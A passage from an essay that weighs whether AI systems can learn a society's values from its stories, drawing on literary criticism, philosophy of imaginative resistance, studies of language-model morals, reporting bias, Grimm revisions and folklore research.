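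Perhaps a learner could follow the characters' sympathies instead, since Bennett argues that sympathy saves Jim. Bennett recommends checking one's principles against one's sympathies, though he would not always put sympathy first. Clarke replies that Huck's sympathies are products of the same society as his principles. When Jim talks about stealing his children, Huck feels sorry for the slave owner, whom he has never met, and expresses no sympathy for the children. Later, when Jim gives up his chance of escape to stay with Tom, who has been shot in the leg, Huck notices that this doesn't fit what he was taught about black people. But he decides that Jim must be "white inside", making an exception for one man and keeping the rule. A machine that learns from examples could make the same mistake.

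Critics disagree about what the ending of *Huckleberry Finn* endorses. Clarke follows the scholars who read it as an allegory of the twenty years after the Civil War, when black Americans were legally free but state authorities did what they could to keep them unequal. On that reading, Twain condemns Tom's game and Huck's part in it. The critic Leo Marx, whom Clarke quotes, thought the ending undermined the whole novel. An essayist in VQR, a literary quarterly, lays out the usual case for the book's moral integrity, which treats Huck's decision to sacrifice himself for Jim as the climax, then questions whether that case is adequate. Holton admits that he doesn't know what to make of these chapters and mostly leaves them out, citing Hemingway's advice to stop reading before them. A training label of just "approved" or "disapproved" would hide a disagreement that specialists still haven't settled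 after 140 years.

### Tricksters and unreliable narrators

Much simpler stories than *Huckleberry Finn* raise similar problems. Anansi, the spider of Ghanaian folklore, wins all the world's stories from the sky god by tricking and capturing a python, a leopard and a swarm of hornets. Riedl expected antagonists to break the rules and suffer for it, but Anansi breaks them and is the hero. A learner that imitates him will learn to deceive, and one that judges his actions by their results will learn that deceit succeeds. The audience may simply enjoy seeing a small animal outwit large ones, and few of them come away intending to cheat their neighbours. In other tales, Anansi's greed makes a fool of him, so a learner can't draw a consistent lesson from the outcomes.

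The unreliable narrator of Edgar Allan Poe's *The Tell-Tale Heart* boasts about how carefully he murdered an old man, and offers his care as proof that he is sane. Only he praises the murder, and readers discount his praise. They have to make the opposite correction for Huck, who blames himself for the best thing he does. No simple rule for adjusting what narrators say about themselves would handle both, and many other narrators are reliable and need no adjustment.

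### What carries over from an invented world

Authors have great freedom to decide what is true in a story, even if it is true nowhere else. If the author of a fairy tale writes that a dragon lives under the castle, then in that tale it does. Readers use their knowledge of the real world to fill in what the author leaves out, for example that the princess upstairs needs to eat. They also take lessons from the story, and a learner has to know which ones to take.

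Facts about dragons obviously don't apply to the real world, but it's harder to tell which norms do. In a fictional kingdom, guests might have to leave anything made of iron at the door because iron poisons their host, a dragon. The rule is useless at a real dinner party, but the reason behind it, that one shouldn't poison one's host, still applies. A learner therefore needs the reason as well as the rule, and labels don't necessarily record the reason. Frazier and colleagues, for example, had people label conduct in science fiction by the standards of the fictional universe, so a label could show that an act was improper there but not whether it would be improper in the real world.

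David Hume discussed a related difference in 1757, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*. He was happy to read about princesses who fetch water from the spring and kings who cook their own dinner, which he called "innocent peculiarities of manners". He also had no objection to villains in poems, but he could not enjoy a poem that described vicious conduct without condemning it, so his complaint was about endorsement rather than depiction.

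Modern philosophers have turned Hume's remark into a puzzle. *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality* (Walton, 1994) starts from works of other ages and cultures that contain ideas we disagree with, some of which we accept easily while others ruin our pleasure. In Walton's best-known example, a story states that a woman called Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby, because it was a girl. Readers will accept that in the story Giselda exists and killed her child, but they resist accepting that she was right, even though authors are supposed to decide what is true in their stories. Philosophers call this *imaginative resistance*. Tamar Gendler describes it as a "doubling of the narrator", in which the reader stops treating the sentence as a fact about the story and starts treating it as the narrator's opinion.

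Philosophers disagree about why readers don't accept a story's claim that a wrong act is right. Walton suspects that they can't imagine it. Whether an act is wrong depends on facts about the act, and we may be unable to conceive of that dependence working differently. Brian Weatherson develops this idea with a story about a driver, Craig, who shoots a couple for holding up traffic with an argument in the fast lane. The story ends with the statement that Craig did the right thing. Weatherson thinks this fails because no fact in the story supports it. An author could presumably make the shooting right by adding facts, such as that the couple were about to blow up a crowded bridge, but not just by saying so. Others think that readers could imagine Craig being right but are unwilling to. A third group holds that the phenomenon hardly exists outside examples that philosophers have carefully constructed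 to produce it.

*Morality Tales* (2011), a Crooked Timber blog post, argues that the morality we accept in fiction differs all the time from the one we live by, so readers don't have to either reject a story's deviant morality or adopt it in life. This seems right about a good deal of popular fiction. People cheer for an avenger in a Western but would call the police if a neighbor did the same things. If so, readers can protect their values from a story either by rejecting its moral judgments or by accepting them only within the story.

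### A learner that does not balk

A system that learns by predicting text does neither of these things by default. The sentence about Giselda is just more text to predict, and training on it makes the model slightly more likely to produce similar sentences. This matters little in a large corpus, which will also contain much writing that condemns infanticide. From that writing, the model can learn to predict that readers will object to the sentence, and perhaps that a narrator who says such things can't be trusted. In the terms used earlier, it can *know* that people resist.

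It is harder to see how a learner could acquire its own resistance from stories alone. *Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance*, a philosophical paper, argues that when we read fiction we partly leave behind our beliefs about the world but keep our emotional attitudes, which then determine what counts as right or cruel in the story. Human readers have these attitudes before they open the book, but a machine that is supposed to get its values from stories has none when it reads its first one. To judge a story whose own verdict is missing or perverse, the machine would already need the values that the stories were meant to supply.

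Children arguably face the same problem and mostly overcome it, starting with picture books in which the wolf is plainly bad and reading Poe later. A machine might likewise learn from the obvious cases first and use them to interpret the difficult ones. This plan is reasonable, but it gives enormous influence to whoever chooses the early stories, and it leaves out what children learn from real people.

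Early lessons can also be bad. Holton quotes Twain recalling that as a schoolboy he "had no aversion to slavery", because the local newspapers printed nothing against it and the preacher taught that God approved of it. A reader who still held those beliefs might have resisted the idea that Huck was right to hide Jim. Resistance protects whatever values the reader already has, so a learner that acquired it would not necessarily be safer.

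### What readers and models take from a story

Developmental psychologists treat the ability to draw a lesson from a story as a milestone in children's comprehension, but even adults draw different lessons from the same story. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) gives the example of Aesop's fable in which a hard-working ant refuses to feed a grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share. Some tests compare a model's answer with the moral the author attached to the tale. Wu and Piper argue that there is no single correct answer and that a good model should reproduce the spread of human answers.

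Wu and Piper chose one novel from each of 14 countries with different main languages, took its plot summary from Wikipedia and machine-translated the summary into the other 13 languages. Three people from each country then wrote a moral for every story, making 588 morals. Seven language models also wrote morals for the stories in the role of native speakers from each country. To compare the morals, they turned them into vectors and measured the cosine between them, much as Quixote does to match events with actions.

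When two people wrote morals for the same story in the same language, the morals had an average similarity of 0.43. The average between a person's moral and a model's was 0.47 for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest models in the study, though newer ones have since overtaken them. These two models therefore matched a typical person's moral more closely than another person did. Wu and Piper think the models produce something like the average of human answers, which tends to be closer to each answer than the answers are to one another. The five smaller models did worse than people.

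The models' morals varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals. Only two small models varied more than people did, and Wu and Piper attribute this to the poor quality of the morals those models wrote.

They interpret the result as cultural flattening, but their own figures suggest that much of the missing variety may be variety among individual readers. Two people from the same country agreed only slightly more than two people from different countries, by about 0.01 on a scale where typical agreement was 0.42. Most of the variation among the human morals therefore comes from individuals, not countries. It's also unclear how firmly the data support even this small difference between countries, since its p-value is 0.054 in the main text and 0.005 in the regression table. A model that answers in 14 languages is still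 one model, whereas the human morals came from 588 people.

The models were also told to give a moral that reflected values "important and widely accepted in your culture", while the survey asked people for the central lesson or message of the story. The models' instruction may have pushed them towards safe answers. Wu and Piper also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked AI-generated. This could have made people and models seem more different than they are, although the main results held when they put those morals back.

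The content of the morals is more interesting for Riedl's proposal. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o check every moral against ten basic values from a standard psychological theory, such as security, benevolence and power. It found none of the ten in 35.9% of the human morals, compared with 2.6% of the models' morals. With Gemini as the judge, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%, so the share depends heavily on the judge, but it was higher for the human morals both times. The models' morals concentrated on widely shared values such as benevolence and security, with little on less popular ones such as power and hedonism.

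After reading the summary of the Korean novel *The Hen Who Dreamed She Could Fly*, a German participant wrote that "Fate takes strange paths", and a Dutch one that "Fate always finds you". GPT-4o wrote about selfless love and sacrifice. Both human answers are good responses to a story, but neither contains a value that an agent could act on. Riedl's proposal treats stories as a way to convey values, but people often take something else from them.

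Across more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals for five of the stories, participants nonetheless preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones under every condition tested. Among the human morals, they slightly preferred those from their own country. A developer who used such ratings to decide what a system should learn from a story would get the narrower set of lessons.

In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) asked for norms instead of morals. They took plots from English Wikipedia for 80 films, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. Annotators with ties to each country wrote three to five rules for every film, in the form "it is immoral to carry on an affair while being married". GPT-4o wrote its own rules for the same plots. Other annotators from the four countries then rated both sets of rules.

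They found GPT-4o's rules about as accurate as the human ones, and every average rating was at least 3.8 out of 5. The human rules were 0.2 points more accurate for China, and GPT-4o's were 0.1 points more accurate for the United States. The paper calls the American difference insignificant but reports a p-value of 0.003. GPT-4o's rules were also less specific to the country, which may help explain their accuracy, because nearly everyone will agree with a sufficiently general rule. Telling the model which country to think of made no significant difference. The annotators all had to have lived in the country in question, but many now lived in English-speaking countries. The plots were also in English, so the study may understate how much the norms differ.

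Liu and colleagues asked annotators for rules that the plot brought to mind and that people in their culture would also accept. The task therefore asked about what a society accepts, which may differ from what a film approves. A romance about two people who fall in love while married to others may bring to mind the rule against affairs while encouraging the audience to hope that they break it. GPT-4o could write that rule, and annotators could rate it as accurate, but neither step would require judging whether the film supports the rule.

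The same gap appears in a test based on television. *VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese series, including *Friends* and *The Office*. A large Google model generated a norm for each clip and labeled whether the characters kept or broke it, and three people from the relevant culture corrected the results. They changed 18% to 26% of the entries for each American show and 42% to 53% for each Chinese one. The researchers then kept 542 items on which most annotators agreed, and tested seven smaller, openly available models on whether the characters had kept or broken the norm.

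The best scores were 71.5 out of 100 for the American clips and 64.9 for the Chinese ones, on a measure that gives equal weight to the two answers, "kept" and "broken". Characters kept the norm in 64% of the American items and 83% of the Chinese ones. A program that always answered "kept" would therefore score 38.9 and 45.3. The model LLaVA-Next-Video scored 39.0 and 45.3, so it seems to have detected almost no broken norms. Across the models, the odds of recognizing that a character had kept a norm were 57% higher for American clips than for Chinese ones. The study found no clear difference for broken norms, but it had fewer examples of them.

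Working out what a story endorses requires more than recognizing when a character violates a norm. Six of the eight series are comedies, and the researchers note that characters in comedies may break norms for comic effect. When the boss in *The Office* insults an employee, he plainly breaks a norm of American workplaces, but the audience may be laughing at him, at the employee or at the norm.

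## Which events and whose stories get told

Comedies need misconduct, and most other stories need at least something out of the ordinary. An episode of *The Office* in which the boss was considerate to everybody would be hard to sit through. The psychologist Jerome Bruner called this pattern "canonicity and breach". A story has a familiar script in the background, such as the one for eating in a restaurant, and it is worth telling because something breaks that script.

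Before a learner reads anything, people have therefore decided which events are worth telling. Authors, editors and translators then decide which stories reach print and in what form. Both kinds of selection bear on premise 1, that stories reflect the values of the culture that produced them.

### One robbery in a thousand visits

Suppose that one pharmacy visit in 1,000 is a robbery. Someone tells the story of an ordinary visit with probability 0.001 and the story of a robbery with probability 0.5. From 1,000 visits, one can expect 999 × 0.001, or about 1, story of an ordinary visit and 0.5 stories of a robbery. Robberies are a thousandth of the visits but a third of the stories. In general,

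$$\frac{\text{robbery stories}}{\text{ordinary stories}}=\frac{\text{robberies}}{\text{ordinary visits}}\times\frac{t_R}{t_O}$$

where t_R and t_O are the probabilities that someone tells the story of a robbery and of an ordinary visit. Here the ratio t_R/t_O is 500.

Collecting more stories doesn't help, because a third of the roughly 1,500 stories from a million visits would still be about robberies. A learner that knew the ratio could divide by it, but the stories don't contain it. A town with twice as many robberies, each half as likely to become a story, would produce almost exactly the same collection. The learner needs information from outside the stories to distinguish the two towns.

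Quixote's designers avoided the problem by paying people to describe ordinary visits, which raises t_O enormously. Riedl also points to children's books about going to the doctor or the first day of school. Adults tell these stories because the child doesn't yet know the script, which makes an ordinary visit worth describing. A machine doesn't know the script either, but very little fiction is written for readers who don't.

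### Reading the norm off the breach

Riedl also has a good reply to this worry. When a story highlights an unexpected event, the reader can infer that the opposite is normal. A pharmacy robbery is worth telling only where people usually pay. The robbery story may even teach the norm better than a story about an ordinary visit would, because the customers scream and the pharmacist calls the police, whereas nobody in an ordinary visit shows disapproval of theft.

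Some sentences make this inference easy. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) gives the example "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt". The word "but" shows that the writer expected an injury, so a reader can conclude that people who crash their cars often get hurt. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least daily. These inferences work because the wording marks the expectation and there is only one obvious alternative. A reader learns much less from "Molly handed me a blue pencil", which shows only that pencils are not always blue.

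Values pose a more serious difficulty, because some stories present a breach of usual behavior as right. A story about an official who refuses a bribe is most worth telling where officials usually take them. Reversing the breach gives the descriptive norm, that officials take bribes, but loses the injunctive norm, that they shouldn't. Reversing the robbery works for both norms, since robbery is both unusual and wrong. To know whether to reverse a breach or imitate it, a learner has to know whether the story presents it as right, which is again the problem of endorsement.

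Breaches of social norms can also become routine in stories. The betrayed wife and the swindled innocent are stock characters, and the audience of a detective series expects a murder every week, so an episode without one would be surprising. A learner trained on such series would have to distinguish events that violate social norms from events that depart from the genre's conventions.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether language models could use disappointed expectations to choose the likelier of two outcomes of an event. For example, a girl who finds a bug in her cereal might lose her appetite or pour milk in the bowl. The basic method compared the plausibility a model assigned to sentences such as "As a result, she lost her appetite". Shwartz and Choi then added sentences such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite",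 which make sense only if losing it was the expected outcome.

The additions lowered accuracy for four of the five models. The best model went from 61% to 60%, on a test where always giving the more common answer scores 55%. One reason was that the models handled negation badly. They treated it as plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, the cook's eyes did not water. Today's models process text far better, so this failure is probably weak evidence about them, but the inference still depends on small words like "yet" and "not".

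### What people leave out of writing

Other writers skip the ordinary, as storytellers do. Gordon and Van Durme call the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them *reporting bias*. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. Adding their counts for "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings breathing to 1.9 million. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". The United States had about 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but plane crashes appeared in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

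They say this happens because people leave out what everyone knows and talk about what interests them. People also mention what they value, even when it is unsurprising. A report on a forest fire will give the number of homes destroyed but probably not the number of chipmunks killed. This partly helps Riedl's proposal, because what people choose to mention is evidence of what they care about. But people can care about something without approving of it, as their interest in murder shows.

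Early language models made the distortion worse. Shwartz and Choi compared how often people do various things with how often the models predicted the verbs for them. On a measure of mismatch where 0 is perfect agreement, raw counts from web text scored 2.94, while the three models scored between 3.08 and 3.77. The models were closer than the counts to the real frequencies of some everyday actions, such as eating and blinking, but they exaggerated rare ones such as dying. When the researchers had a version of GPT-2 continue a story in which a man turns on the faucet, one result was "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere".

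Larger models have corrected at least one kind of reporting bias. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, since a yellow banana hardly needs describing. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) asked people about the colours of 521 common objects and found that models' answers matched the misleading text more closely than they matched people's perception. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the test with much bigger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). For objects with one typical colour, counting words in books gave the right answer 44% of the time, while the largest version of GPT-3 was right 82% of the time after seeing five examples. They suggest that the bigger models may have picked up on longer passages, or on words such as "most", that simple counts miss. They also warn against generalising from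 colours.

The warning was reasonable. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from captioned pictures. People caption a photo "at the game today!" and don't add that 37 people are standing behind a field. The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in one collection of about two billion say where things are in relation to each other. Bigger models, more data and captions from other languages did not teach the models the skills they lacked. Captions from annotators told to include what people usually omit did help. Quixote got its stories in essentially the same way.

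A larger corpus can fill a gap only if someone has written down the missing fact. Many people have written that bananas are yellow, and many have written that one should wait one's turn, in etiquette columns, school rules and angry forum posts. Such writing may be part of the reason GPT-4.5 estimated Americans' everyday norms so well. If so, much of its accuracy came from texts that aren't stories, and Riedl's imagined corpus of a society's fiction would lack most of them.

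Models may also select what to include when they tell stories themselves. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) summarises experiments from 2023 in which models passed a text along a chain, each retelling the previous version. Like people, the models were biased towards keeping threats and social information.

### Crime on television

Crime drama allows a direct comparison between fiction and life. Soulliere (2003), in *Prime-Time Crime*, counted 113 crimes in 63 episodes of *Law & Order*, *The Practice* and *NYPD Blue* from the 1999–2000 season. Of these, 80% were violent and 7% were property crimes. The FBI's figures for 2000 are close to the reverse, with violence making up about 12% of the serious crimes it counted and property crime the rest. Murder, the staple of these series, accounts for less than 1% of crimes that Americans report to the police, according to Discover's *How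 Do Police Dramas Shape What We Think of Real-Life Officers?*

The murders on television also differ from real ones. Medical Xpress (2009) describes a comparison of *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* with national data on violent deaths, which found the largest differences in alcohol, relationships and race. Real killers and their victims have often been drinking or taking drugs, but a drunken quarrel in front of witnesses presumably makes a poor mystery. So a learner could not fix the problem just by giving murder less weight, because the murders shown are themselves a selection.

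Scholars have long disputed whether such stories change what viewers believe. In the 1970s, the communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross proposed that people who watch a lot of violent television come to see the world as more dangerous than it is. Heavy viewers were more fearful, but critics replied that many of them lived in more dangerous places. In a Toronto study, the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for neighbourhood crime.

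Jamieson and Romer (2014), in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas*, avoided this problem by comparing years instead of viewers. Students counted violent sequences in 475 hours of popular dramas from 1972 to 2010, and the researchers compared the counts with Gallup polls. In years when television violence was above its long-term trend, the share of Americans afraid to walk alone at night near their homes was also above its trend. Americans were no more likely in those years to say that crime in their area had risen. The analysis uses only 25 years of polling and can't rule out some other cause that affected both television and fear. Jamieson and Romer suggest that dramas frighten viewers by drawing them into the story, without changing their estimate of crime in the real world.

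Discover describes a survey on a different subject that found the opposite. White respondents who watched crime dramas were more likely to hold beliefs about police work that matched the programmes. Watching may not have caused the beliefs, but the two results are compatible if fiction has more influence on matters that viewers can't check. Most people have some idea of whether their own street is safe, but few have watched an arrest. A system that learns only from text can't check stories against its own experience, so any correction must come from other texts.

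### The people who choose

An event that someone finds worth telling reaches a corpus only if an author writes it down, a publisher accepts it, a translator translates it where necessary, and someone digitises it. The probabilities of passing each step multiply, so a large imbalance can arise without any one gatekeeper being very prejudiced. Suppose that two groups have equally many stories to tell, and that a story from one group is one and a half times as likely to get through each of these four steps. The corpus will then contain 1.5⁴, or about five, stories from that group for every one from the other.

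These choices can also bring stories closer to a culture's values. Publishers want to sell books, and readers don't usually buy stories whose heroes disgust them, so a bestseller is better evidence of what many people will tolerate than an unread manuscript is. But it is evidence about the people who buy books, and gatekeepers also change the stories they choose.

The best-known case is the *Children's and Household Tales* of Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm, published in two volumes in 1812 and 1815. The brothers presented the tales as the heritage of the German common people, but many of their storytellers were educated young women from middle-class families in Kassel, some of French Protestant descent. The brothers dropped "Puss in Boots" and "Bluebeard" from the second edition, in 1819, because the tales were too obviously French. Readers had also complained that the collection was unsuitable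 for children, and the brothers said in the new preface that they had carefully removed unsuitable expressions. Wilhelm did most of the revising and continued until the seventh edition in 1857.

| Tale | First edition (1812) | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Snow White | Her own mother orders her killed | A stepmother does (1819) |
| Hansel and Gretel | Their mother wants to abandon them in the forest | Their stepmother does (1840) |
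| Rapunzel | After the prince's visits, she asks why her clothes have become too tight | She asks why the old woman is heavier to pull up than the prince (1857) |
| The Frog King | Once the frog is a prince, the princess lies down beside him | He becomes her husband, as her father wishes (1857) |
| Cinderella | The stepsisters cut their feet to fit the shoe | Doves also peck out their eyes (1819) |
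| How Some Children Played at Slaughtering | A boy playing butcher kills the boy playing the pig | Removed (1819) |

The revisions protect mothers and hide sex, but they don't consistently reduce violence. Cinderella's stepsisters and Rumpelstiltskin both suffer more in 1819 than in 1812. Rumpelstiltskin runs away angry in the first edition and tears himself in two in the second. Wilhelm seems to have tolerated cruelty when it punished the wicked. One version of the slaughtering story, which has no villain and no punishment, was dropped in revision. In it, a judge offers the young killer an apple or a gold coin and lets him go when he chooses the apple.

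Someone who trained a system on the 1857 edition of the Grimms' tales might find that mothers in German folktales are nearly always loving and stepmothers murderous. This pattern comes partly from Wilhelm Grimm's revisions. The revised editions are evidence about the culture too, as the 1812 edition is. His changes are good evidence of what he thought respectable parents would object to, and the success of the later editions suggests that he judged those parents well. For someone studying the injunctive norms of nineteenth-century German book buyers, the differences between editions may be more useful than either text alone, but a system trained only on the last edition can't learn those differences.

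Translators altered the tales again. In the Grimms' "Frog King", the princess breaks the spell by throwing the frog against the wall in a rage. In Edgar Taylor's 1823 English version, she lets the frog sleep on her pillow for three nights, and then he turns into a prince. Taylor's change means she is rewarded for keeping a promise, however reluctantly, rather than for losing her temper. Project Gutenberg, a free online library, offers Taylor's version in its English *Grimms' Fairy Tales*, so a model that learns the story there will learn the moral about keeping promises. Collectors of oral tales elsewhere also made choices, and the folklore catalogues that scholars use to compare societies reflect them.

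### The novels in the training data

People also choose the books that language models learn from, often for reasons that have nothing to do with values. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) traces the use of novels to BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels that OpenAI used to train the first GPT in 2018. Google used it, along with Wikipedia, to train BERT. Researchers liked BookCorpus partly because it contained whole texts with the sentences in order. The collection reflected commercial fiction of the early 2010s, including much romance and fantasy. To rebuild it, Roland and So collected novels from Smashwords, a website for self-published books.

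Later collections were much larger. The journalist Alex Reisner examined the roughly 170,000 books that Meta used to train its model LLaMA and found that about a third were fiction, including novels by Margaret Atwood, Stephen King and Zadie Smith. Most of the books had appeared in the previous twenty years. Companies don't generally publish lists of their training books, so nobody outside them can say exactly which novels the current leading models were trained on, or in what proportions.

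Roland and So also tested what novels add by training two versions of BERT on two billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on three parts Wikipedia to one part novels. On passages from novels that neither version had seen, the version trained with novels guessed a hidden word correctly 66% of the time, compared with 54% for the other. On Wikipedia articles, the version trained with novels was slightly worse overall but better on some words, such as "you", "she", "know" and "want".

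They then read, for each of fifty authors, the passage where training on fiction had improved the predictions most. All fifty passages had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point or climax, such as a fight, a first meeting or a confession of love. Fifty passages and one old model are a small basis for a general claim, and two literary scholars decided what counted as a turning point. Still, the result fits Bruner's account. Most of what BERT learned from novels and could not have learned from an encyclopedia was how people behave at moments worth telling about.

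### Whose culture a corpus reflects

Riedl and Harrison hoped that a machine could learn the values of the culture that produced the stories. For Taylor's version of the frog prince, that culture could be that of the people who told the tale to the Grimms, Wilhelm Grimm himself, the German parents he was trying not to offend, or Taylor's readers in England. These people would not all have approved of the same behavior in the princess. For BookCorpus, the candidates include the writers who published on Smashwords, their readers, and the researchers who needed a large file of consecutive sentences.

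"The culture" behind a corpus is therefore best understood as everyone whose choices shaped it, with more weight for those who could reject or rewrite other people's stories. This group is seldom the same as a nation or a people. It helps to name the group as narrowly as the evidence allows. Researchers can survey people who bought American romance novels in 2012 to find out whether they share the heroines' values, but would struggle to decide whom to survey about "our culture".

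This also weakens Riedl's objection that whoever curates the stories claims to know better than the whole society. Wilhelm Grimm and every publisher since had already left some stories out. A developer who uses the corpus unchanged accepts their judgement, usually without knowing what they removed.

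## How well stories match the norms of the societies that tell them

Despite selection on this scale, economists, psychologists and literary scholars have found some resemblance between stories and norms by comparing thousands of stories with surveys and ethnographic records. How useful this resemblance is to a learner depends on what counts as a match.

### Between societies, within one, and over time

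Suppose researchers collect the stories told in three towns, count how often things end badly for queue-jumpers in them, and ask the residents what they think of queue-jumping.

| Town | Stories in which the queue-jumper comes to grief | Residents who think queue-jumping is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Northam | 10% | 80% |
| Midham | 20% | 85% |
| Southam | 30% | 90% |

Stories and norms match perfectly when the towns are compared with each other. The more often a town's stories end badly for queue-jumpers, the more of its residents disapprove of queue-jumping. But the match within each town is poor. Someone who had only Southam's stories would conclude that jumping the queue usually works there, and could not guess that nine in ten residents think it wrong. The reverse is also possible. If 85% of the stories in all three towns ended badly for queue-jumpers, the stories would be about right for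 each town but would not show how the towns differ.

Stories can match the differences between towns and still fail to reflect changes over time. Suppose disapproval falls by 40 points in every town over the next fifty years, while grandparents keep telling the same stories. The towns would still rank in the same order, so researchers would find the same perfect correlation as before, even though the stories reflected none of the change.

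An agent that has to behave properly in Southam needs Southam's stories to match Southam's norms. Riedl and Harrison meant their hypothesis to apply to any culture, so it also requires differences between societies' stories to match differences between their norms. Because many of any society's stories are old, it also matters whether they still match its norms after those norms change. Researchers have mostly tested the match between societies, which is the least demanding of the three because it requires only that stories and norms differ in the same direction.

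### A catalogue of 958 oral traditions

The largest test uses the life's work of the folklorist Yuri Berezkin. He consulted more than 6,000 books and articles in 32 languages and recorded which of 2,564 *motifs* occur in the stories of 958 peoples. A motif is an episode or image found in the tales of more than one people. The most widespread, in which a hero's in-laws set him difficult tasks or try to kill him, occurs in the stories of 355 peoples. The median people has 62 recorded motifs, and the Yeyi of Botswana have one.

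In *Folklore*, the economists Michalopoulos and Xue (2019) first checked whether the catalogue reflects anything about the peoples in it, since it might not if peoples migrate and borrow each other's stories. They measured the share of each people's motifs that contained words related to a topic and compared it with the local geography. Earthquakes feature in 0.3% of the motifs of peoples living within 100 kilometres of an earthquake zone, compared with an average of 0.16% across all peoples. Where the mean annual temperature is below 10°C, 1.4% of motifs mention ice, frost or cold, twice the share in warmer places. Crops are more common in the stories of peoples on fertile land, and rivers in the stories of peoples who live near one. The link between local lightning and storm motifs was weaker.

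The motifs in a society's stories can be compared with its customs using the *Ethnographic Atlas*, George Murdock's compilation of the customs of more than 1,200 societies. Among peoples who live mainly by fishing, a median of 5% of motifs involve fish, compared with 2.3% among peoples who don't fish. The median society in the atlas has no motifs about kings, queens or princes, but in centralised societies they make up 2.7% of motifs. Peoples whose gods reward and punish human conduct have more rewards, punishments and supernatural beings in their stories.

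These links are real but loose. How a people gets its food explains 23% of the variation in the share of its motifs about herding, but only 9% for hunting. Anyone guessing from folklore alone whether a people lived by hunting would often be wrong.

### Tricksters, contests and gender roles

Berezkin recorded what happens in a story but not its moral, so words such as "honesty" and "courage" rarely appear in his catalogue. To identify values, Michalopoulos and Xue paid Mechanical Turk workers to read the motif descriptions and classify what happens in them.

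The researchers started with 281 motifs that mention cheating, deceiving or tricking. About 15 workers read each motif and judged whether the character behaves antisocially and whether the character gets away with it. Of the 224 motifs with antisocial behaviour, the trickster succeeds in 46% and fails or is punished in 36%. In most of the rest, the outcome is unclear. For each country, the researchers took the share of motifs in which tricksters fail and subtracted the share in which they don't. They then compared the result with survey answers about whether most people can be trusted.

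They classified contests and dangerous challenges in the same way, by whether the character comes to harm, and compared the results with people's willingness to take risks. For gender, workers classified 1,073 motifs by the stereotypes the characters fit, such as violent, submissive, physically active or busy with housework. From these classifications they built a measure of *male dominance bias*, which is high when men in a country's folklore are more dominant and active than women, and less submissive and domestic. The table gives the main results. A standard deviation measures how much countries or people typically differ from their average.

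| Folklore measure | Across countries | Among adult children of immigrants in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Tricksters fail more often (by one standard deviation) | Trust is 0.35 standard deviations higher (104 countries) | More trusting (6,554 people) |
| Contests more often end in harm | Less willingness to take risks (76 countries), fewer patents (140) and fewer new companies (147) | For each extra percentage point, 1.4 to 1.9 points less likely to be self-employed (6,063 people) |
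| Male dominance bias is higher (by one standard deviation) | Women's participation in paid work is 0.39 standard deviations lower (174 countries) | Women more likely to be housewives, and both sexes readier to put men's jobs first, by 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations |

Lesotho and Eswatini (formerly Swaziland), two small, landlocked countries in southern Africa with one main ethnic group each, illustrate the gender result. In the study, only Lesotho's folklore shows men as less violent than women. Swazi folklore shows men as exceptionally active and doing exceptionally little at home. About 60% of women in Lesotho are in the labour force, compared with 41% in Eswatini.

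These links are modest. Male dominance bias accounts for about 14% of the variation in women's participation in paid work. Using it to guess each country's figure would make the typical error only about 7% smaller than guessing the world average every time. The trickster measure, together with the controls, explains about 20% of the variation in trust, which would cut the typical error by roughly a tenth. Other measures of gender in the stories, such as whether men are cleverer or more sexual than women, were unrelated to women's participation in work.

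Michalopoulos and Xue found clearly that countries with more successful challenges in their folklore are more willing to take risks. They also write that stories in which challenges end in tragedy go with less risk-taking, but the evidence for this is weaker. When they separated the possible outcomes, the estimate for failed challenges was −5.1 with a standard error of 4.9, so it could easily be due to chance.

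#### What a trickster's punishment means

The trickster study shows that stories can reflect differences in norms between societies and still misrepresent the norms within each one. In the average country, the share of motifs in which tricksters get away with it is 2.5 percentage points higher than the share in which they don't. In Togo, at the bottom of the list, the gap is 11.3 points, but this doesn't show that people there approve of fraud. A machine that learned from the most common outcome would conclude from most countries' folklore that deceit usually succeeds, even in countries whose people trust one another.

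Michalopoulos and Xue ask whether a people with many stories about punished tricksters is likely to be trusting or distrustful. They expect it to be trusting, because the stories would reflect a low tolerance for cheating. But a people plagued by swindlers might also enjoy hearing about swindlers who get what they deserve. The surveys supported the researchers' expectation, which a system with only the stories could not have checked.

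#### Controls and the children of immigrants

Scholars have recorded more motifs for peoples whose folklore they have studied thoroughly, and early collectors had different interests from later ones. The researchers therefore controlled for the number of publications on each people's folklore and the year of the earliest one. They also repeated most comparisons within continents, since African countries, for example, resemble each other in many ways besides their folklore. The link between tricksters and trust remained, though it became statistically weak in one of the two surveys.

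These controls can't rule out a common cause. Peoples who lived in larger communities in the past tell more stories of failed tricksters, and societies that needed strangers to cooperate may have developed both the stories and the trust. The gender results may also have a common cause, since male dominance bias is higher among peoples who traditionally used the plough and among those whose men did most of the farm work.

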